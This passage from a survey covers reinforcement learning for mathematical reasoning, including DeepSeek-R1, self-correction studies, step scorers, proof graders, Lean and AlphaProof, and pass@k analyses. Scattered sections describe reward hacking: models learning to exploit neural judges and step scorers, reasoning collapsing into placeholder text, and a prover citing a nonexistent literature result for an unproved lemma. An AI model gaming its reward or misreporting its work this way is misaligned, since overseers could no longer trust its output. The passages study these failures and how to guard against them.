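*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization* trains the model with help from a copy that has already been through reinforcement learning. In one of the 16 solutions for each problem, the copy replaces a token whenever it assigns the new model's choice a much lower probability than the new model does. These altered solutions count in training only if they are correct, and the copy is no longer used after 60 steps. This speeds up progress early in training, but developers have to complete a full training run beforehand.

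*Rufus-Air* concludes that, for a model with strong supervised fine-tuning, the gains from reinforcement learning depended more on how well the problems were selected and the answers checked than on the exact objective. In its experiments, reinforcement learning raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 68.2% to 73.5%, but lowered the scores on the 2025 and 2026 AIME by 2.6 to 2.8 points, to about 88%.

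### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to get mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to reason before answering and to put markers around the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the markers.

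The training data listed in *DeepSeek-R1* include 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests to international olympiads, and about twice as many questions on coding, science and logic. Training took 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. The paper reports that training made 1.6 passes through the data. That would imply about 208,000 questions, far more than the paper lists, so the true size of the training set is unclear.

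The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final average as 71.0%, the figure available in early 2025, before DeepSeek revised its paper. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

Some of a rise like this can come from learning the expected format. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, another model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% on 500 problems from MATH, but *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes that its base model scores low with the prompt used in that test. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mainly changed a small model's formatting, while a longer run added a modest gain in reasoning.

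Formatting can't explain most of R1-Zero's improvement, though. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat version of the same base model, could already answer questions but solved only 39.2% of AIME problems. Memorisation is another possible explanation. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but accepts that reworded copies may have remained. However, R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after July 2024, when the base model's training data ended, and that score is hard to explain by memorisation.

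R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't favour length. This was probably because longer solutions, with more checking and more alternative approaches, were right more often. Both length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Solutions don't always get longer, though. In *Where and What to Reward?*, solutions to MATH problems stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, compared with 466 for the base model.

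R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data. This is to be expected when the reward depends only on the answer and the markers. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but made coding results slightly worse.

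To make a more useful model, DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning with imitation. It took correct, readable solutions by R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model on several thousand of the results. The table gives the scores, in percent, of R1-Zero and of the models along the way to the finished DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
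|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, first version | Imitation of several thousand solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1, third version | Imitation of 800,000 examples, from the base model again | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, finished | Reinforcement learning with broader rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The third version matched R1-Zero on the AIME by imitation alone, but most of the examples it imitated were correct solutions by the second version, so they were a product of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently pass on most of the ability once reinforcement learning has found good solutions.

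DeepSeek had skipped imitation in R1-Zero because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. The results don't test this directly, because the researchers didn't train the same base model on a comparable number of human solutions. The finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME but worse on the Chinese olympiad, where it scored 78.8%.

R1-Zero also doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do with a model trained only on human writing. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add generated text to the base model's data, but it found that the data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, which the researchers think let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

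### Later runs from base models

*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied the same approach to a base model with a trillion parameters. After the first of three stages of reinforcement learning, which used no human-written solutions, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. Reward and solution length rose steadily over the first 2,800 steps, and the model kept improving when the developers switched to new training data. The second stage added another loss to sustain the improvement, and the third trained the model to adapt how long it reasons.

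The trillion-parameter model gained much more from this training than a version with 104 billion parameters. The developers say this is because a model can explore only as far as its existing knowledge allows. This fits how training on groups of attempts works, since a stronger base model solves more of the hard problems at least occasionally and so has more to learn from.

For most base models, outsiders can't check whether the problems used in reinforcement learning already appeared in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, along with the training problems, which they had filtered to remove any overlap with the pretraining and mid-training data. *Inherited, Not Invented* tested the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version on 500 MATH problems and found that its score rose from 52.3% to 84.9%.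 This gain can't come from recalling answers to the training problems, though mid-training already included many worked solutions by other models.

### Learning to catch mistakes

A model's early mistake tends to make later steps wrong too, so a model that notices and corrects its mistakes has a large advantage. Human text contains few examples of such corrections because, as *Physics of Language Models* points out, people who notice an error in an article usually delete it, so readers never see the error or the correction. Three experiments tried different ways of supplying these examples.

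*Physics of Language Models* added corrections to the pretraining data. A program generated its word problems, which describe quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school and the number in each classroom. The usual mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. The researchers inserted such false starts into the training solutions at random, and followed each with a marker for going back and then a correct step.

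Models generally did better when their training data contained more false starts, up to a 50% chance of one before each step. On the hardest problems of one type, which took 23 operations to solve, a model trained with these errors reached 94% accuracy, compared with 78% for a model trained on the same number of tokens without errors. The problems in training took at most 15 operations.

Surprisingly, models trained on these errors didn't make many of their own. When the training data had a 20% chance of a false start, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The false starts were scattered errors, and a correct step was still the most likely continuation. A consistent, uncorrected error would probably have done more harm, as it did in Krestnikov's experiments.

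The same study found that noticing a mistake is much easier than correcting it. Even when a model had been trained only on correct solutions, a small classifier could tell from its internal state, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when the researchers used this classifier to send a model back after each detected mistake, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on the corrections didn't help much either. Training all the parameters worked but needed about as much data as pretraining. If this holds for ordinary models, corrections should be part of pretraining.

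In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction through supervised fine-tuning. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four artificial errors. In one example, a false carry turns 9872 + 86380 into 106252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct total, 96252. The loss didn't count the errors, so the models were trained only to recognise and correct them.

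This raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points compared with training on correct solutions alone. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. Results may have been better on Sudoku because checking a move is easier than finding one, while checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it.

The models had learned to correct artificial errors but often missed errors that a model had made on its own. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of those made by a version of the same model trained on correct solutions. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of such errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it wrote the same wrong step again.

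In multiplication, the program that produced the artificial errors could reproduce at least 95% of the models' own errors exactly. But it placed errors at random, whereas a model makes an error where the context makes the wrong step likely. The same context can then make the error hard for the model to detect.

Wu and colleagues think this helps to explain why reinforcement learning has worked better, since it trains a model on its own mistakes. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because they didn't run reinforcement learning on the same tasks. GRPO's arithmetic does show how it could work. Suppose six of a model's eight solutions contain the same slip. Two of the six correct it and reach the right answer, and the other four don't. The two solutions without the slip are also right. Half of the solutions are therefore right, so each right solution has an advantage of +1 and each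 wrong one has an advantage of −1. The correction appears only in right solutions, so the update makes it more probable. The slip appears in two right solutions and four wrong ones, for a total advantage of −2, so the update makes it less probable.

R1-Zero's text is consistent with this. During its training, the number of words such as "mistake", "check" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold, though part of the increase may come simply from the solutions getting longer. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. DeepSeek's researchers call this sudden change an "aha moment" and treat it as a sign that the model had discovered a new way to reason.

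*Inherited, Not Invented* gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning usually creates this habit. It found that this training rarely introduces "wait" into a model that didn't already use it, but can make the word more frequent in one that did. In the mathematics version of Olmo 3, the word's frequency rose from about 5 to 13 per thousand tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero made its large gain on MATH while writing the word only four times in 2.4 million tokens. A model can check its work without writing "wait", so these results are evidence about where the word comes from and only indirect evidence about self-correction.

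In the third experiment, from *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B on 500 MATH problems. For some of the problems, the model had to continue from a wrong first step and was rewarded only if it still reached the right answer. In one of their test problems, the first step gives each angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n, which makes each angle of a seven-sided polygon an impossible 252 degrees.

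The table shows how many of 100 problems each version of the model solved:

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31 | 20 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41 | 19 |
| Openings with calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Openings with reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Openings with both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at solving problems from scratch, but no better at recovering from someone else's mistake. Training on both kinds of flawed opening seems to have helped with recovery without hurting performance on ordinary problems. But 24 and 19 differ by only five problems, and each figure has a standard error of about four. Amjith and colleagues say that the results don't support strong conclusions about the flawed openings.

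The set-up also gave the method little chance to work. The model wrote only two solutions to each problem, so it could learn from a problem only when one was right and the other wrong. At a success rate of 20%, that happens in at most 32% of pairs. A limit of 1,024 tokens left little room to find an error and start again. The flawed openings came from another model, GPT-4o-mini, so a model that learned to recover from them might still miss its own mistakes, as the models of Wu and colleagues did.

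## Checking the steps: graded reasoning and machine-checked proof

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can make wrong steps more probable.

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The solutions are 2 and 3, so the answer is 5. The solutions of ax² + bx + c = 0 add up to −b/a. A model writes that they add up to b/a, then misreads b as 5 instead of −5, and gets 5/1 = 5. The two sign errors cancel, and the solution earns the full reward. Unless all the other attempts in the group are right too, the GRPO update makes both errors more probable. On x² + 5x + 6 = 0, the same reasoning would give 5 again, but the right answer is −5.

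Training on many such equations should eventually discourage this shortcut, because it fails whenever b is positive. Proofs are harder to grade because they often have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often judge faulty proofs to be valid.

### When the written steps don't matter

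In the example above, the answer at least follows from the false steps. A model can also write steps that have almost no effect on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to look for this in small models before and after reinforcement learning.

The first is the causal importance of the reasoning. The researchers cut a chain of thought of T tokens after the first k, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer that it had given after the full chain. The importance is

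(1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a probability of 90% before it writes any steps, and the probability stays there, the importance is zero.

The second measure is sufficiency. The researchers deleted the answer from the chain of thought and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times.

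Yu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix puzzles and sorting, basing the reward only on the final answer. The importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. In a Llama model, the reasoning for one number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the prompt's placeholder text.

They also trained copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. So the model seems to have stopped using its written steps mostly on tasks it could do without them.

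On the hardest level of MATH, the same training had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding the answer can therefore improve the reasoning too, at least on problems that a small model can't solve without reasoning.

Two remedies worked on the weaker tasks. The first was to train the model on 64 worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, this raised importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65, and it also improved accuracy. The second was to add importance or sufficiency to the reward, which raised both and left accuracy about the same.

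But neither measure tests whether the steps are true. The solution with two sign errors would probably do well on both, because another model could apply the same false rule and get the same answer.

### Scoring each step

A process reward scores the steps of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a large scale. One fixed model wrote solutions to MATH problems, and people marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, up to the first mistake. In the quadratic example, they would have marked the rule b/a as incorrect and stopped there. The full dataset has 800,000 of these labels.

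Human labels are expensive, so the researchers focused on labeling solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that had wrong answers. They retrained the scorer several times as new labels came in.

The scorer is a language model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. The product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81. If one of the four gets 0.1 instead, the score falls to 0.09, even if the final answer is correct.

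Lightman and colleagues had the fixed model attempt each problem many times, then used the scores to pick the best attempt. This solved 78% of a representative part of the MATH test, clearly more than using a scorer trained only on final answers. That second scorer had learned from about ten times as many solutions, 100 for each problem, so the two training sets weren't directly comparable. The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that process rewards make a model reason better.

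Developers can also use step scores as rewards in training. The false rule b/a would then get a low reward even in a solution with the right answer. But a model trained this way can learn to exploit the scorer. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, ten trivial steps at 0.99 add up to 9.9, while four useful ones at 0.95 add up to only 3.8. Multiplying the scores creates the opposite incentive. Twenty sound steps at 0.95 have a product of only 0.36, so a model can raise its reward by leaving out steps the scorer might fault.

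The scorer learns from human labels which steps people accept, so it can give a high score to a false step that most labellers would accept. Checking steps against human judgment removes errors that people recognise when they look carefully, but it can't be relied on to remove misconceptions that the labellers share.

### Grading whole proofs

When DeepSeek trained R1, it avoided using neural networks to judge mathematical answers because models learned to exploit them. It later trained such a judge for proofs, but DeepSeekMath-V2 includes several safeguards against exploitation.

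Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a grader that lists a proof's faults and gives it a score. If the experts' score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's reward is

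1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has the same weakness as a reward for final answers. The grader could give a flawed proof the right score and justify it with faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second one's mark. The average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. The mark comes from the second grader, though, so it isn't an independent measure of the improvement.

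The researchers also had to train the proof-writing model to assess its own work. When asked for a proof and an assessment together, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The researchers based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, and the same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

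As the proofs got better, their faults got harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers stopped using experts to label them. Instead, the grader analysed each proof many times, further checks confirmed or rejected the faults it reported, and the proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses. Spot checks showed that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

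For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones, for up to 16 rounds, until a proof passed all 64 checks. Expert markers found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

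Repeated grading is good at catching faults that a grader notices only occasionally. If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching a fault, a faulty proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. But the same model wrote and checked the proofs. If it never recognises some kind of fault, 64 checks are no better than one, just as a majority vote can't remove an error that most solutions share. The experts' marks suggest that this seldom happened on these contests, where the proofs for the fully solved problems had all passed the 64 checks.

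### How Lean checks a proof

Lean checks each step against fixed rules of logic, so its verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the step looks. The user first states the theorem in Lean's language. This small theorem says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap_parts (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The text before ":=" is the statement. P and Q can be any propositions, h is the assumption that both hold, and the goal is Q ∧ P. The lines after "by" are the proof, and each one is a tactic, a command that changes the list of goals. The tactic "constructor" splits the goal into two goals, Q and P. The second part of h proves Q, and its first part proves P.

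If a model wrote h.1 for the first of these goals, Lean would report an error, because h.1 proves P and the goal is Q. When no goals are left, a core program called the kernel checks the complete proof. A writer can use the word "sorry" to leave a gap, but the theorem doesn't count as proved until the gap is filled.

This verdict can serve as a reward. It covers every step, so a model can't get the reward by making errors that cancel out. For example, it couldn't use the false rule that the solutions of a quadratic equation add up to b/a, because it would first have to prove the rule.

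Lean also exposes gaps that a reader could miss. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, read the best failed attempts of a system that writes Lean proofs. The system often moved a problem's whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, a helper statement that nearly restated the theorem. In other attempts, it described an unproved lemma as a known result from the literature when no such result existed. In an ordinary written proof, either could have looked like a legitimate step.

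### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed that reinforcement learning with Lean could reach olympiad level. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. A 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate human proofs from about 300,000 examples, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person chose next.

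Training AlphaProof by reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing many versions of the same problem. A bad translation was still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

The network suggested tactics and estimated how hard the remaining goals were, and a search program used both to decide which lines of proof to explore. Each tactic subtracted one point from the score, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a proof split into separate goals, only the longest branch counted, which encouraged splits into parts of similar difficulty. The main training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

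AlphaProof also trained while working on very hard problems. Gemini-style translation could supply general practice, but a difficult theorem may need its own methods, so the system generated simpler or more general variants of the problem and learned from those it could solve. This let it learn even when every attempt at the original problem failed.

Experts translated five problems from the 2024 IMO into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof proved three. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A separate system solved the geometry problem. The combined score was 28 out of 42 points, equal to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

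AlphaProof was first trained on human text and proofs, so it could have learned human habits, including bad ones. Reinforcement learning then kept only proofs that Lean accepted. This is one of the clearest cases of later training filtering out invalid steps, though the network may still overlook the same approaches that people do.

### Provers in 2026

AlphaProof's best result on its test portion of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, was 56.1%. By September 2026, five provers had solved all 672 problems in the full collection, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). One of them was Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover. A proof took about six hours and cost $74 on average, including failed attempts, and the most expensive cost $1,469, according to the company's *Aleph prover* (2026).

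PutnamBench no longer separates the best systems, but the *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* (2026) still does. In November 2026, Axiom Prover was first, with 264 hard theorems solved, including the classification of the 230 symmetry types of crystals and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. In early June, ByteDance's Seed Prover had led with 45, though new problems may account for part of the increase. Most of the theorems already had a published proof in ordinary language, so a high rank mainly shows that a system can turn difficult known mathematics into complete Lean proofs.

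Some of the new systems don't need a model trained specially for Lean. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) reports that general models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were enough to solve every problem of that year's contest.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found the same on open research problems. Their most elaborate system, which could use AlphaProof, solved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They then gave those nine to a much simpler program, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor smaller Gemini models in the same loop solved any.

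These results suggest that Lean's feedback can make a model's output dependable without further training. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already been through post-training, so the results don't show that a base model could do as well.

### What Lean can't settle

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. If the assumptions in a statement mistakenly include a contradiction, such as a whole number being both even and odd, any conclusion follows from them and Lean will accept the proof.

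Such mismatches are fairly common. While working through PutnamBench, Aleph Prover found 28 problems, about 4% of the total, whose Lean statements didn't match the English. People checked the corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them.

On research problems, even the original wording can be unclear. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system proved two results about the density of sets of numbers, using the usual definition of density. The problems were then reworded to specify two other definitions, and the system solved those versions too. It also solved the real-valued version of a problem about functions from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Green explained that he had meant complex-valued functions, and settling that version took a further search for a counterexample.

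Sometimes a problem has no single obvious formal statement. One problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. In the existing Lean version, the task was to find the number, but the benchmark needed statements that a system could prove or disprove, so *FrontierMath Erdős* formalises each possible answer as a separate statement.

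Tests can catch some of these mistakes. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system had to prove that the formal definition of each number sequence gave the right first few terms before it tried to prove conjectures about the sequence. People still reviewed the successful proofs to check the statements.

Lean also doesn't check whether people can learn from a proof. The leaderboard accepts any correct solution, even if the code isn't readable or reusable. Aleph Prover's proofs average 924 lines, and the longest has 7,598. Proofs of research results can be longer. *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated two papers on Erdős problems into Lean, and one set of results took 14,592 lines.

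A long formal proof can still be useful to a reader, because it states each lemma exactly. The mathematicians who worked with Tsoukalas and colleagues said even failed attempts helped them understand a problem. Lean had already checked the finished parts, so they could concentrate on the gaps. But the team also wrote some of the proofs in ordinary language, which suggests that the Lean code alone wasn't the best explanation.

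### Cost, coverage and human error

| Check | Main cost | What it can check | Errors it removes | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step scorer | Human labels, 800,000 in Lightman and colleagues' study | Worked solutions similar to the labelled ones | Slips and false rules that labellers recognise | Misconceptions that labellers share |
| Proof grader | Expert scores in training, then 4,096 analyses to begin each hard problem | Proofs in ordinary language | Gaps and faults that the grader notices at least sometimes | Faults that it never notices |
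| Lean | Stating the theorem and writing out every step, about $74 for a Putnam problem with Aleph Prover | Anything that someone has stated in Lean | All invalid steps, however many people would accept them | A statement that doesn't say what its author meant |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because the figure for Aleph Prover includes finding the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system cost a few hundred dollars to run for each Erdős problem it solved, but that figure excludes the much larger cost of the 344 it didn't solve.

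Lean's coverage depends on Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems. Gaps in Mathlib kept AlphaProof from attempting olympiad geometry, and Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in fields that Mathlib covers well. A proof grader can assess an argument in any field, including one with no Lean definitions yet, but its approval is weaker evidence than a Lean check. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using Lean as a filter, so that experts review only proofs that Lean has accepted.

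## Does post-training add ability or bring out what the base model has?

If a base model can reason soundly but seldom does, post-training may recover that reasoning. If the base model can't solve a problem at all and the trained model can, training has added the ability rather than recovered it. Scores on single attempts would rise in both cases, so researchers compare pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, before and after training.

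Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@100 is only about 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k once k reaches 14. The trained model is therefore better for getting a good answer in one attempt, but the base model might be better for someone who can sample many answers and check them quickly and reliably.

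A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write a correct solution to any problem. Whether it "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts we allow. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it has only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so for practical purposes it can't solve the problem.

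### The crossing in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtake trained ones in practice too. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other developers had trained on GSM8K and MATH using GRPO. The tests ranged from GSM8K to olympiad problems. The researchers allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems and Minerva (a set of quantitative problems), and up to 1,024 on the 2024 AIME.

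The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models with stronger training, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started with a lead of up to nearly 30 points on the AIME but eventually fell behind. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

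Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its good solutions more often, without teaching it new ways to reason. As further evidence, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ)).

Here p(yₜ) is the probability that the base model gives to the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. The perplexities of the trained model's solutions were in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so the base model could easily have written them. But this test used only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step with low probability. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%.

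The researchers also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems and measured the results, in percent, at several points:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

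After step 150, pass@1 kept rising quickly on the training problems but barely rose on new ones. Some of the later fall in pass@256 may therefore come from training too long on a small set of problems.

The evidence that reinforcement learning reduces the number of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it adds only a few. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms. On the new problems, three (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) had a pass@256 between 69.2% and 69.7%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH, all six were slightly above the base model.

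*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that a base model could already solve the problems that training seemed to have taught it. The experiment used 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. With sampling, the base model was right in 23.5% of attempts and solved all 29 problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each.

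### Lucky guesses, short training and easy tests

At large k, some of the base model's successes could be luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly at least once, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had at least one for 23 out of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally get right without any written reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems that they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution for five out of six, and the trained model for four out of six.

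These numbers are small, but they suggest that luck isn't the main explanation. The researchers found the same crossing in programming, where a program must pass every test and a guess would almost never succeed.

A more serious objection is that the training was short. The run in the table had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base version at every k. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that it can. In *ProRL*, prolonged reinforcement learning produced solutions that the base model hadn't found even with extensive sampling. But longer training alone can't be enough, since pass@256 fell as the run in the table went on.

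The tests may also have been too easy to reveal new ability. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of the 500 MATH problems within 256 attempts, leaving only 19 that a trained model could newly solve.

### Problems beyond the base model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the difficulty of the problems matters by controlling everything a small model learned. They used a program to generate word problems about settings such as zoos and schools. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used GRPO to train copies of it on problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

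On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 by up to 42 points. Training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. It also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or much too hard.

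These results may explain why researchers have disagreed. Experiments on ordinary school and competition problems, which pretraining covers well, would mainly show better reliability, while experiments on less familiar problems could show new ability. The model was tiny and the setting artificial, so the exact ranges don't apply to larger models.

A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves during training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this limit by using a small number of solutions from a teacher. They had a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times, then picked 10 problems it solved only after many attempts and 10 it just failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.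 They did this three times, choosing new problems each time.

The new training raised pass@256 on MATH and two years of the AIME by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these, but the total fell only to 350, so 38 cases that had been solved before must have become unsolved.

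This is good evidence that a mixed method can help a model solve more problems, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas, and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of the choice of problems. Also, at least three of the five starting models had already been post-trained.

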